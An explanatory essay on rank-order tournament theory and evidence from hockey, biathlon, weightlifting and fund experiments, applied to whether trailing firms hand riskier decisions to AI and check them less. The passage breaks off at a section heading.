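# Rank-order tournaments and the pull on trailing competitors to hand riskier decisions to AI

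## Contests paid by rank and the argument about those who fall behind

A rank-order tournament is a contest in which the reward depends on a competitor's place in the ranking, not on its absolute performance. Promotions, league titles and scholarships for the top fifty candidates all work this way. Economists have studied such contests formally since the early 1980s, at first as a way to make employees work hard. They later noticed that a competitor who is behind may do well to accept a bet that loses on average, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. The same reasoning may apply to how much companies, investment funds and armed forces leave to AI systems when they trail a rival, and to how closely they check the results.

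An ice hockey team that is losing late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its own net empty. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) estimates the effect using the 2015–16 National Hockey League season. With both sides at full strength, each has about a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one side pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%. Over a full minute, the team with the empty net can expect to concede about 0.14 more goals than it scores, so the move worsens its expected goal difference.

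The league, however, awards points for wins and ties and none for a loss, whether by one goal or two. Conceding another goal therefore does the trailing team almost no harm, while scoring one can save it from defeat. In Asness and Brown's model, a team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, but coaches have usually waited until the last minute or so. A team two goals down should do it with 13 minutes left. If the team ties the game, the goalkeeper goes back on. Asness and Brown call the move insurance because it makes defeat less likely, even though it makes the goal tally more volatile.

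### From pay by output to pay by rank

The theory usually starts from Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), which compares two ways of paying people whose effort an employer cannot easily watch. Under a piece rate, a worker earns a set amount for each unit of output, as a salesman on commission does. Under a tournament, the employer fixes a larger and a smaller prize in advance and gives the larger one to whoever produces more. The margin of victory does not affect anyone's pay.

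They wanted to explain executive salaries. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president, even though their skills have not tripled. The jump makes sense as a prize, since it gives everyone lower down a reason to work for the top job. Tournaments are also practical when it is cheaper to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced, which is often the case for managers but seldom for salesmen.

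In their model a worker's output is the sum of two parts, skill (μ) and luck (ε). The worker chooses μ and pays a cost C(μ) that climbs ever more steeply, while ε comes from a distribution that nobody controls. With two identical workers, a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂, each invests in skill up to the point where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more skill. On the right, g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be nearly equal, in which case a little more skill decides the contest. A wider gap between the prizes therefore leads to more effort. When luck plays a larger part, close finishes become rarer and workers put in less effort, so the employer has to widen the gap to compensate. Lazear and Rosen showed that, for workers who are indifferent to risk, well-chosen prizes produce the same effort as a piece rate.

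Workers in this model cannot choose how large a part luck plays, as Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote. Economists who studied research races were already treating risk as a decision at about that time. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, lists papers on risk in research contests from 1980 and 1986. For tournaments of the Lazear–Rosen type, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, credit the idea to a 1987 working paper by the economist Stephen Bronars. Bronars considered two competitors who can change course partway through, and pointed out that the leader has a reason to reduce risk and the one behind has a reason to add it.

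Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, then let workers in a Lazear–Rosen tournament choose both the average and the spread of their output. The only equilibrium had too much risk and too little effort. As the condition above indicates, high risk and low effort go together because effort seldom decides the contest when luck plays a large part, so neither worker has much reason to work hard. Hvide proposed giving the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output. The two workers start level, though, so the result is about what tournaments do to everyone in them, which is separate from Bronars's point about someone who has fallen behind.

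### Leaders, laggards and gambles

The leader is the competitor ahead at a given moment, and a laggard is one that is behind but still competing. The gap is the difference in their performance when the next choice comes up. The hockey team, for example, faces a gap of one goal with six minutes to go. A team can go from laggard to leader and back in one game, so a theory about laggards is about what the same competitor does in different positions.

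Variance is how widely a competitor's possible results spread around their average. A gamble, in the narrow sense used here, is a choice that widens the spread without raising the average, and may lower it. Putting money into a risky project with a high expected return is an investment, which would make sense for a company in any position. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, builds this distinction into a model of a two-person race. Each competitor can take a safe action, which moves it forward at a steady rate, or a risky one, which moves it forward by chance and may be slower on average. Only the trailing competitor takes the risky action if it is no better on average, but both take it if it is better by a wide enough margin.

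The opposite of gambling is locking in, where a leader picks the lowest available risk to protect its lead, as when a hockey team that is a goal up falls back to defend.

In *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022), competitors take more risk simply by working faster. Working faster produces more but also causes more mistakes, and in the model these effects cancel out on average. Speed therefore changes only the risk, by widening the spread of results. One of the paper's examples is a lawyer who works 80 to 100 hours a week to make partner. The long hours help on most evenings, but on one the tired lawyer sends a client's confidential information to the wrong person.

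Competitors face a similar choice with AI. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people made before, as when a fund lets a model place the trades its portfolio manager used to place. Oversight is human checking that can stop or correct the system's decisions, which takes time or money. The manager might approve every trade, look at one in twenty, or only keep the power to switch the system off. So a competitor who wants to move faster with AI can hand over more decisions, or hand over the same ones and check fewer of them.

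### Why several prizes can work like one

Few real contests have a single prize. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, find tournament-like rewards in promotions, patent races and mutual funds' competition for investors' money, and in many of these the runners-up get something. The differences in value between the prizes matter. In weightlifting, the sport they study, the first three athletes win medals, sponsors mainly back medallists, and the gold medallist gets most of the fame.

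Suppose first place is worth 100, second 30, third 10 and fourth 5. A competitor in third place can take a bet with equal chances of moving up or down one place. The competitor would gain 20 or lose 5, so the bet is worth taking even though it doesn't improve their rank on average. If the prizes were 40, 30, 20 and 10, the same bet would only break even. When rewards rise steeply near the top, a competitor gains more by moving up a place than they lose by moving down one, which is a milder form of the hockey team's situation.

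Chen and colleagues rely on this when they model mutual funds as a contest with one winner. Investors put new money into the funds that rank highest at the end of the year, and managers earn fees in proportion to the money they hold. The single prize simplifies how managers are rewarded, leaving out the ordinary fee they earn on assets they already have and the chance that a manager who finishes near the bottom gets fired. The second omission could matter a good deal. If managers lose their jobs for coming last, rewards also drop steeply at the bottom, and a competitor near the bottom still has something to lose.

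A fixed standard can also create a flat stretch in rewards. Lazear and Rosen observed that an employer could pay one amount for output below a standard and a higher amount for output above it, with the same effect on effort as a contest paid by rank. A start-up that will get its next round of funding only if it reaches a target by June faces this kind of reward, and it too may see little difference between a near miss and a bad one.

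### The argument applied to AI

Put in terms of delegation, the argument has four premises.

1. Reward depends on rank.
2. The laggard knows it is behind and can still win.
3. Delegating more to AI, or checking it less, is a gamble open to the laggard.
4. The laggard does not bear the whole loss if the gamble fails.

Therefore laggards delegate riskier decisions to AI than leaders do.

Each premise could fail separately. If reward follows output, so that a company with the second-best product still earns roughly what that product is worth, a bet that lowers the product's expected value also lowers the company's expected earnings.

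Competitors can find it hard to know their position, even in sport. On 28 January 2026 the Portuguese football club Benfica was beating Real Madrid 3–2 in the last seconds of a Champions League match, but needed one more goal to pass Marseille for the 24th and last place in the playoff round (NBC Sports, 2026). The coach, José Mourinho, sent the goalkeeper into the opposing penalty area for a free kick, and the goalkeeper scored. According to AP's *Goalkeeper's stoppage-time header sends Benfica to Champions League last 16*, Mourinho said afterwards that he had no idea whether 3–2 was enough. The gamble was right, but if 3–2 had been enough, he would have left his goal open for nothing. A company that cannot see what its rivals have built but not yet released often faces the same uncertainty. A gamble also helps a laggard only if it is close enough to the leader. In Liu's model, the follower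 takes the risky action however poor its average return, but gives up altogether once the gap is too wide.

Of the argument's premises, the one about delegation draws least on tournament theory. An AI system that does a job better than people on average attracts the leader too, so a firm's adoption of it can be explained without reference to falling behind. A system that is only more consistent than people would narrow the range of results, which should appeal to the leader as a way to protect the lead. Being behind becomes a special reason to delegate only if delegation widens the range of outcomes with little or no gain on average.

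A goal into an empty net hurts nobody outside the rink, but a bad decision by an AI system can harm others. If the loss falls only on the firm that took the risk, which may lose a client or face a lawsuit, it is a private setback. If it also falls on rivals and outsiders, it is a shared disaster, which is what most formal models of AI races assume. Gürtler and colleagues describe a case with elements of both. A hospital manager who fears closure encourages doctors to talk patients into expensive treatments, and one unnecessary operation goes wrong. The patient is injured, and the hospital pays compensation and moves closer to closing. The more of the damage falls on the competitor that took the risk, the worse it is for that competitor to lose badly rather than narrowly.

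### Everyone cutting corners, or only those behind

The conclusion about trailing competitors differs from the simpler claim that competition makes everyone cut corners. Much of tournament theory supports the simpler claim. In Hvide's model, two workers start level and both take too much risk. In Whitmeyer's model, where all competitors are alike, more unequal prizes raise the average of everyone's output and make it riskier. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that people take more risk as rivals become more numerous and closer together.

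These results concern the overall level of risk in a contest, while the argument about laggards concerns the difference in risk between those behind and those ahead. If competition pushes everyone towards AI, a new rival should lead every firm to delegate more and check less, and knowing which firm was trailing would not help predict how firms respond. If the argument about laggards is right, the same firm should loosen its checks when it falls behind and tighten them when it regains the lead. Both could be true at once, which makes them hard to tell apart in an industry where every firm delegates more each year.

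Laggards can delegate riskier decisions than leaders either because falling behind makes them bolder or because leaders become more cautious while laggards carry on as before. Bronars expected both effects. Compared with having no ranking, the first increases the danger of accidents and the second reduces it.

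## Why variance helps the competitor who is behind

Bronars expected laggards to add risk and leaders to shed it, and both effects follow from a short calculation. Suppose a leader is ahead of a laggard by d with one stage of a contest left. In that stage, each adds a random result to their score. The two results are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread, is σ₁ for the leader and σ₂ for the laggard, and the variance is its square.

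### The laggard's chance of winning

Only the difference between the two final totals matters. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Here it averages −d, because the laggard starts d behind, and its variance is the sum of the two separate variances. The laggard wins if the difference comes out above zero, which happens with probability

P(laggard wins) = Φ(−d / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

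Φ(z) is the chance that a normal variable with average 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. When d is positive, the number in the brackets is negative and the laggard's chance is below one half. A larger σ₁ or σ₂ increases the denominator, which moves the number towards zero and raises the chance towards one half, but never past it. If the two are level, each wins half the time, however much their results vary.

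If the gap is 1 and both competitors have a standard deviation of 1, the denominator is √2, about 1.41, and the trailing competitor wins 24% of the time. If the trailing competitor switches to a method with the same average but a standard deviation of 3, the denominator rises to √10, about 3.16, and that competitor wins 38% of the time.

With the wider spread, the chance that the laggard finishes more than three units behind also rises from 8% to 26%. In a contest that rewards only the winner, a heavy defeat is no worse for the laggard than a narrow one.

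The laggard would therefore accept a lower average in exchange for more variance. If the riskier method lowers its average by half a unit, the laggard still wins 32% of the time, compared with 24% using the safer method. It breaks even when its average falls by c, where (1 + c)/√10 = 1/√2, so c = √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The laggard then expects to finish 2.24 units behind instead of 1, but wins exactly as often as it would with the safer method. A laggard two units behind would accept a fall twice as large.

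### The leader's reply

The formula treats the two variances alike, so a leader with erratic results helps its rival. If the leader's standard deviation were 3 and the laggard's 1, the laggard would again win 38% of the time. The leader therefore wants as little variance as possible. Locking in completely, with a standard deviation of zero, would cut the laggard's chance from 24% to 16%. But once the laggard has raised its own standard deviation to 3, locking in does little for the leader. It cuts the laggard's chance only from 38% to 37%, because nearly all the variance in the contest now comes from the laggard.

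In the two-player version of Chen and colleagues' single-winner model of mutual funds, the managers simultaneously choose their risk, each picking a standard deviation between zero and a fixed ceiling. Taking risk carries no penalty and does not change the average return. In the only equilibrium, where neither manager would want to change their choice alone, the leader takes no risk, however small the lead, and the laggard takes the maximum. This holds for any symmetric, bell-like distribution with a single peak.

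The leader avoids risk because adding a little would lose it more contests than it would win. Good luck would turn some of its narrow losses into wins, and bad luck would turn some of its narrow wins into losses. Because the laggard's results cluster around its own average, which is below the leader's position, the leader has more narrow wins than narrow losses.

Without a ceiling on risk, the trailing competitor would choose unlimited variance and win half the time, and the lead would be worth nothing. In practice, how much a trailing competitor can gain depends on how risky its available methods are. If the riskiest thing a firm can do with an AI system only slightly widens its range of results, being behind gives the firm little reason to do it.

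### Why a third competitor changes the result

A leader with several rivals has to beat the best of them, so it can sometimes gain by taking risks too. Suppose two laggards are each one unit behind, both with a standard deviation of 3. If the leader takes no risk, each laggard has a 37% chance of overtaking it, and the chance that at least one does is 60%. The leader therefore wins 40% of the time, compared with 43% if it takes the same risk as the laggards. Against only one of these laggards, the leader does better by taking no risk, winning 63% of the time instead of 59%. The same is true against two laggards when the lead is three units, where it wins 71% of the time instead of 63%.

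The best of several random results tends to be high, because only one of the rivals needs a lucky break. Its distribution also has a longer tail at the top than at the bottom. A leader with a narrow lead is therefore, in effect, behind the rival result it will probably have to beat. Chen and colleagues show that the leader should take maximum risk if its lead is smaller than the most likely value of the best rival result, and lock in its lead if that lead is larger than both the most likely value and the median. In the example with two laggards, the most likely value is about 1.5 units and the median about 1.6. Between these values, the best choice depends on the ceiling on risk. Each extra competitor raises the lead needed before locking in is the better choice, and the result also holds when a group of top finishers gets the prize.

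The trailing managers take maximum risk in all these cases. Everyone also takes maximum risk at the start, when nobody is ahead, because only the manager who gets in front gains the chance to lock in the lead. That chance is worth nothing with a slim lead, most with a moderate one, and little with a huge one, because a manager that far ahead would probably win anyway.

In this model, competitors who fall behind take the same risks as before, while a competitor with a comfortable lead takes fewer. Chen and colleagues find that leading mutual funds do cut their risk, but trailing funds cut theirs too, which the model does not explain. If the model held for firms using AI, trailing firms would delegate riskier decisions to AI than the leader does, but only because the leader had become more careful.

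However, this depends on risk not lowering the average result. Pulling the goalkeeper worsens a hockey team's goal difference on average, so teams do it only late in games they are losing. When a gamble lowers the average result, competitors have a reason to save it for when they are behind, so falling behind does change their behaviour. The model therefore fits risks that barely lower the average, such as a fund buying a few volatile shares, better than risks that lower it a lot.

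### When competitors also choose how hard to work

The calculations so far leave out effort. Adding it gives level competitors a reason to gamble, and sometimes gives the favourite one too.

In Hvide's contest between two equal workers, each wins half the time whatever the level of risk. A gamble cannot improve anyone's odds, but it does change the reward for effort. In Lazear and Rosen's condition, the reward for a little more effort is proportional to g(0), the likelihood that the two workers' luck is nearly equal. With normal luck, g(0) = 1/√(2π(σ₁² + σ₂²)), so if both workers raise their standard deviation from 1 to 3, that reward falls to a third. Both can then work less without hurting their chances, so both take the risk even though neither is behind. *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players* (Kräkel, 2007) compares this to an unspoken agreement to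 take it easy, but no agreement is needed. Only the sum of the two variances matters, so either worker can lower the reward for effort for both by taking more risk, and gains by doing so whatever the other chooses.

When one competitor has a fixed head start, both have to weigh how risk changes their odds of winning against how it changes the effort they need to put in. More risk improves the underdog's odds and worsens the favourite's, but it can raise or lower effort. In a close contest, more luck makes effort matter less, so both competitors relax. In a lopsided contest, more luck reopens a result that the favourite had almost secured, so both have to work harder. If luck is normally distributed, the switch comes when the head start equals the standard deviation of the difference in luck, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A small head start can therefore lead both to want high risk, whereas a large one can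 make both wary of it. Kräkel recalls an example of Hvide's in which unequal workers both chose high risk when the difference between them was small. When it was large, the favourite chose low risk and the underdog high risk, as the simple formula implies.

Kräkel also studied players who have no head start but value the prize differently, and the one who values it more works harder. In an example with normally distributed luck, the favourite always picks the lowest risk if the prize is worth more than about 2.7 times as much to the favourite as to the underdog. The underdog may do the same if the maximum risk is low, because giving luck a slightly larger role would improve its odds, but not by enough to justify the extra work.

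Kräkel also raises the possibility that extra risk makes both players work harder. If the favourite's effort rises by more, the favourite could end up with better odds, and the underdog would then want low risk both to avoid the extra effort and to protect their chance of winning. This cannot happen if risk only widens the bell curve without otherwise changing its shape. Both players work harder only if a near-tie becomes more likely. With a wider curve, that requires the gap between them to shrink relative to the spread, which lowers the favourite's odds.

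A favourite can more plausibly gain from risk by making its rival give up. *Risk taking and investing in electoral competition*, by Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck, models an election in which one candidate can raise money more cheaply than the other. One of the two first chooses a high-risk or a low-risk campaign, and then both decide whether to make a large effort. The researchers tested the model on 720 students in Cologne, without mentioning politics. The prize was 100, and high effort added one point to a player's score. Luck added anything from −2 to 2 points under low risk and from −4 to 4 under high risk, with every value equally likely. High effort therefore raised a player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points under low risk, but by only 12.5 under high risk. The researchers varied what high effort cost each player.

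| Cost of high effort (underdog / favourite) | Favourite's predicted chance of winning, low risk | Favourite's predicted chance of winning, high risk | Favourites who chose high risk | Underdogs who chose high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 / 8 | 50% | 62.5% | 33% | 59% |
| 24 / 22 | 50% | 50% | 52% | 49% |
| 60 / 8 | 75% | 62.5% | 32% | 73% |

When hard work costs the underdog 24 and the favourite 8, both should work hard under low risk, because 25 percentage points of winning probability are worth more than either cost. Under high risk the underdog should stop trying while the favourite carries on, so the favourite gains by gambling. When the costs are 24 and 22, high risk should make both stop trying, which keeps their odds even and saves them the cost, much as in Hvide's contest. When the costs are 60 and 8, the underdog should never work hard, so risk affects only the odds and the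 favourite should play safe.

In theory, the underdog should always choose high risk. This holds even in the contest with effort costs of 24 and 8, where high risk cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 37.5%, because the 24 it saves on effort is worth more than the chance of winning it gives up.

The students came closest to the theory when risk affected only the odds, with 73% of underdogs gambling and 68% of favourites playing safe. Few favourites gambled to discourage the other player. Kräkel and colleagues suggest this is because about 53% of the favourites expected the underdog not to try even under low risk, in which case playing safe is right. About half the underdogs indeed did not try under low risk. When the costs were nearly equal, underdogs were as likely to play safe as to gamble. Those with the largest disadvantage were the most likely to gamble, though more than a quarter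 of them played safe.

Liu finds another motive for the leader to take risks in a race where the follower can drop out. It applies when the risky action is faster on average than the safe one, but not by enough for the leader to choose it for speed alone. The leader still takes it once the follower is close to quitting, because a good result would end the race and a bad one is unlikely to let the follower catch up from so far behind. An observer would see the leader taking more risk as its lead grew, although the action is not a gamble in the narrow sense because it has the better average.

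### Shared bets and mistaken positions

The formula assumes that the two competitors' luck is independent. Taylor (2003), in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, considers two funds that each choose between a risky investment and a riskless one. According to Chen and colleagues, the result is that the leading fund takes more of the risk that all funds share, the opposite of the usual prediction.

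The leader can sometimes take more risk than the laggard. Suppose both funds can either buy the whole stock market or hold cash. If they make the same choice, their order doesn't change and the leader wins, so the leader wants to copy the laggard and the laggard wants to do the opposite. Say there is a 30% chance that the market rises enough for a laggard that bought to overtake a leader in cash, and a 20% chance that it falls enough for a laggard in cash to overtake a leader that bought. Either fund would do worse if the other could predict its choice, so each has to choose at random. The leader does best by buying 60% of the time, because it is more likely to lose its lead in a rising market than in a falling one. The laggard does best by buying only 40% of the time. In a model by the economist Basak and a co-author, where funds face limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares to bet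 on a fall in price), funds that are ahead at mid-year also hold more volatile portfolios than those behind.

Chen and colleagues reach the usual result, that laggards take more risk, partly because trailing funds in their model can take risks that the leader cannot copy. A laggard limited to the same bets as everyone else has much less to gain from taking risks.

Competitors can also be wrong about who is ahead. Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, start from Hvide's two equal workers and let each overrate their own ability. Both then believe they are the favourite and see risk as a threat to their lead. If they overrate themselves only slightly, both still choose high risk because their wish to save effort outweighs this concern. If they overrate themselves more, both choose low risk. In one example, the standard deviation of each worker's luck is 2 under low risk and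 4 under high risk, and both choose low risk once they overrate themselves by about 1, roughly half the smaller standard deviation.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto extend this to workers who differ in ability. An underdog who knows it is behind may choose high risk while the favourite plays safe, but with enough overconfidence the underdog plays safe too. The laggard's pull towards risk therefore depends on it knowing that it is behind. A company that wrongly believes its unreleased AI model is the best in the industry would protect a lead it doesn't have. The result applies to people who overrate their own performance, not to those who underrate a danger. A company that overestimated its AI system's reliability could take on more risk without meaning to gamble.

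### A long shot differs from a wide spread

The formula uses a bell curve, which is symmetric, so it leaves out skewness, a measure of how much a gamble's outcomes lean to one side. Suppose a long shot gains 4 units with a 20% chance and otherwise loses 1, while its mirror image gains 1 unit with an 80% chance and otherwise loses 4. Both average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. Against a leader that stands still two units ahead, the long shot wins 20% of the time and its mirror image never wins. If the leader is only half a unit ahead, the long shot still wins 20% of the time, but the mirror image wins 80%.

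A competitor far behind wants a small chance of a large gain, while one just behind wants a likely small gain and will accept a small chance of disaster to get it. Skipping a check that seldom finds a fault is the second kind of gamble, because it usually saves some time but occasionally lets through a very damaging fault.

A limit on losses pushes competitors towards long shots. Suppose a fund worth 1 needs to reach 4 to win. A symmetric bet cannot get it there, because the fund can lose at most 1 and so can gain at most 1. It needs something like a lottery ticket, with a one-in-four chance of reaching 4 and being left with nothing otherwise. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of limit into its model, where competitors can choose any distribution of results with a given average, as long as no result falls below zero.

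Competitors all start equal in Fang and colleagues' model, so it shows how prizes affect everyone in a contest. When the winner takes everything, competitors choose the widest spread of results and lean most strongly towards long shots. When everyone except the last gets the same prize, they choose the narrowest spread and lean the other way. In a laboratory test, participants drew up their own distributions of results on a screen. Prizes that rose more steeply towards the top led to wider spreads and more long shots, as predicted. In the model, taking money from the top prize to raise the bottom one can also increase risk-taking, even though it makes the prizes more equal, because competitors lose less by coming last.

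## How far behind a competitor can be before gambling stops paying

A rushed job usually turns out fine but occasionally goes badly wrong, and that gamble suits a competitor who is only just behind. Gürtler and colleagues built their model around this kind of gamble, and it describes precisely how the size of the gap changes a trailing competitor's choices.

### Speed, mistakes and the gap

Each competitor's performance in the model is

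y = p + s − m,

where p is its starting position, s is its working speed and m is what it loses through mistakes. The loss m is never negative. It follows an exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and large ones rare, and its average equals the speed plus a constant. One extra unit of speed therefore adds one unit to the competitor's best possible result, one unit to its average loss and one unit to the standard deviation of its performance.

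Each competitor also has a natural pace, and going faster or slower is costly. Since speed doesn't change average output, the natural pace is efficient. Some competitors start in a leading position and the rest in a trailing one, and the best performer wins the only prize.

With one leader and one laggard, the laggard's chance of winning is

P = e^(−D/a) · a/(a + b).

D is the distance between the two competitors' best possible results, and a and b are the average losses of the leader and the laggard. The first factor is the chance that the leader loses more than D through mistakes, without which the laggard cannot win. The second factor is the chance that, if this happens, the laggard loses less than the leader's loss beyond D. If the laggard works one unit faster, D falls by one unit but b rises by one.

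Suppose both competitors start at the same speed, with average losses of 1 unit. The table compares the laggard's chances at that speed and at one unit faster, with the leader's speed unchanged.

| Gap (units) | Laggard's chance at the leader's speed | Laggard's chance one unit faster | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4% | 33.3% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 6.8% | 12.3% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
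| 4 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.7 |

Going one unit faster multiplies the laggard's chance of winning by 1.8 at every gap in the table. Laggards in the model always work faster than their natural pace, because doing so always improves their chance and the first small increase in speed costs almost nothing. They speed up less as the gap grows, because multiplying a smaller chance by 1.8 adds less to it. If the prize were worth 100 and the extra unit of speed cost the laggard 3, it would be worthwhile at a gap of two units but not at three.

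In this example, a leader less than half a unit ahead gains from working slightly faster, while one further ahead gains from slowing down. In the bell-curve formula, by contrast, extra variance does nothing for level competitors and helps a trailing competitor most when the gap equals the standard deviation of the difference in luck. When the gamble is to rush, the incentive to gamble is strongest when competitors are level, because a faster worker does better on most days and badly on a few.

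Adding trailing competitors always makes each of them work faster, because each must beat the best of the others and is unlikely to do that with a careful result. Adding leaders makes trailing competitors work faster only when the gap is small. With a gap of two units, a single leader slips by enough to close it 13.5% of the time, but two leaders both do so only 1.8% of the time. Gürtler and colleagues prove these results assuming that the penalty for leaving the natural pace is large enough.

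### Biathletes before the last shooting round

They tested the model on biathlon, in which athletes ski five laps and stop after each of the first four to shoot at five targets. Every miss adds a 150-metre penalty loop. The data cover the 130 World Cup races between the 2016/17 and 2021/22 seasons in which all the athletes are on the course together and the first across the line wins. They measured risk by how fast an athlete skied the final stretch of the fourth lap, just before the last round of shooting, because skiing hard makes aiming harder.

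Athletes who skied that stretch one standard deviation faster missed 6% more shots. In the men's mass start at the 2017 World Championships, one standard deviation was 2.9 seconds on a stretch that took 101 seconds, and the athletes missed 0.63 shots on average in the last round. An extra 6% is about 0.04 of a miss. Each miss adds just under 30 seconds, so the extra misses add only about one second on average, while the faster skiing saves nearly three. Unless the effort slowed athletes down later, skiing faster improved their average time and would be attractive in any position. Gürtler and colleagues assume that highly trained athletes already know their best pace, so any departure from it must hurt their performance somewhere.

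Close rivals did make athletes ski faster. An athlete with one rival less than five seconds ahead skied the stretch 0.2 standard deviations faster than an athlete with nobody that close in front, and two such rivals raised the difference to 0.35. One rival less than five seconds behind added only about 0.05. Athletes also skied 0.018 standard deviations faster for each second closer the next athlete ahead was, and 0.007 faster for each second closer the nearest pursuer was. The fifth athlete ahead had half the effect of the first.

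Most of the support for the theory of laggards comes from this difference between rivals ahead and behind. The test was designed to measure how crowded the race was around each athlete, and the comparison holds the athlete's rank constant. It shows that athletes speed up more to catch a rival than to stay ahead of one. But the effect on mistakes is small. Together, the two estimates imply that one rival just ahead leads to about 1% more missed shots.

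### Weightlifters from first place to seventeenth

Genakos and Pagliero could observe risk more directly, because weightlifters must announce each weight before attempting it. An attempt at a heavier weight is less likely to succeed but counts for more if it does. Their data cover 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best attempt at each lift counts towards the final score. Rankings change a lot during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

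The announced weight rose from first place to sixth and then fell. An athlete in sixth place announced about 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first place, roughly half the usual increase between attempts. That estimate corrects for the influence of earlier attempts on an athlete's current rank. Simpler comparisons give a difference of 0.65 to 0.89 kg. Athletes below sixth were more cautious, and somewhere between 11th and 17th place, depending on the method, they chose the same weights as leaders.

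In the simpler comparisons, the largest difference between neighbouring ranks was between first and second, and the next largest was between third and fourth, where the medals stop. A lifter in fourth place has a medal to gain and none to lose. Athletes close to the rival above and far ahead of the one below also added 1.2 kg, while those in the opposite situation took off 1.2 kg. Near the bottom, a successful lift brought little reward, moving an athlete in tenth place up by only 1.6 places on average, still well short of a medal.

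At the same announced weight, an athlete was also at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed when in sixth place than when in first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to pressure. Success rates were also lower in more prestigious competitions and when many rivals had similar scores. Allowing for tiredness barely changed the result.

Failed lifts can be a misleading measure of how much risk athletes take. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point, so the 1.8 kg that a sixth-placed athlete adds lowers it by about two points, while being in the lead lowers it by ten. Someone who saw only the failed lifts would therefore conclude that leaders took more risk, even though they chose lighter weights. Accident records could mislead in the same way about which of several rival firms had handed the riskiest decisions to AI.

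### A reachable gap, a late stage and known standings

How large a gap a competitor can close depends on how much luck is still to come. Suppose the difference between two competitors moves at random by a standard deviation of 1 in each round. Over four rounds the standard deviation is 2, so a competitor two units behind has a 16% chance of catching up without gambling. With one round left, that chance is 2%. Early on, ordinary luck may be enough, and a gamble that lowers the trailing competitor's average does so in every remaining round. But a gamble also needs time to work, so a bigger gap calls for an earlier one, as it does for a hockey team that is two goals down instead of one.

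The biathletes partly fit this pattern. Close rivals affected their speed more on the fourth lap than on the third. On the third lap, athletes had more time to recover, and their position was a weaker guide to the final result. Firms seldom compete toward a fixed end point, though a funding deadline or a rival's product launch can serve as one.

Competitors also have to know where they stand. In biathlon sprint races, athletes start 30 seconds apart and cannot tell their overall place while they ski. Gürtler and colleagues found that the number of other athletes in sight made no significant difference to speed in these races. That also makes it unlikely that skiers in the other races went faster simply because they had someone to follow.

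### Would hiding the standings reduce gambling?

If trailing competitors gamble because they know they are behind, an organiser could try keeping the scores secret. Gürtler and colleagues recommend this to managers whose staff should avoid risk, because seeing a ranking can make people compete even when their pay does not depend on it. Yet they also recommend hiding interim results from staff who should take more risk, so that everyone believes the contest is close.

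Both could be right, depending on what people assume when they have no information. In the numerical example, a little extra speed benefits a level competitor about 20 times as much as one who is three units behind. A distant laggard who thinks the race may be level will therefore work faster than one who knows the truth. A close laggard who fears being far behind will slow down, and a comfortable leader who doesn't know it has less reason to protect the lead. Secrecy would shift risk from close laggards to distant ones and to leaders, and the total could go up or down.

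Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, tested the effect of information on how carefully people check before they act. They asked 400 students to guess whether most of 15 face-down cards were red or green. Students could turn over 5 to 15 cards before each guess, but had only 100 turns per round, so checking more meant guessing less often. Their score was their right guesses minus their wrong ones. About half the students earned $1.50 a point. The others competed in groups of five. The top scorer in each group earned $2.50 a point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50.

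When students learned nothing about the others, those in competing groups made 1.15 fewer guesses per round, out of about 13, than those on the flat rate, so they checked more, though the difference was only marginally significant. When students saw the others' scores or methods from the previous round, those in competing groups made about one more guess than those on the flat rate. Seeing both scores and methods had the largest effect on students in competing groups.

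The reversal came partly from competing students, who checked less when given information, and partly from students on the flat rate, who checked more when they saw only scores or only methods. Hiding results from staff who are not competing could therefore make them less careful. In an earlier paper on the experiment, *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016) also report that people took more risk when they saw the gap between their own scores and their peers' grow.

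Two features limit what the experiment can show about laggards. Scores reset to zero each round, so nobody had a deficit to make up. Turning over only five cards gave the most variable scores but also the highest average, by a small margin, so checking less was not a gamble in the narrow sense. A study by Eriksen and Kvaløy, which Brookins and colleagues review, comes closer to a pure test of risk-taking. In a simple investment task, more frequent feedback led people to take more risk when they competed and less when they did not.

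Hiding the rankings can also affect performance. Genakos and Pagliero's results suggest that leaders would lift better if they did not know they were leading. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) uses 246,521 observations from bench-press competitions to simulate lifting without pressure from rivals. In the simulation, many lifters choose lighter weights but succeed less often, while others do better.

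A manager can stop circulating a sales ranking, but nobody can withhold the standings from rival companies or states, because they watch each other's products and weapons. Each can hide only its own progress, which leaves its rivals unsure where they stand.

### Calculation, loss and threat

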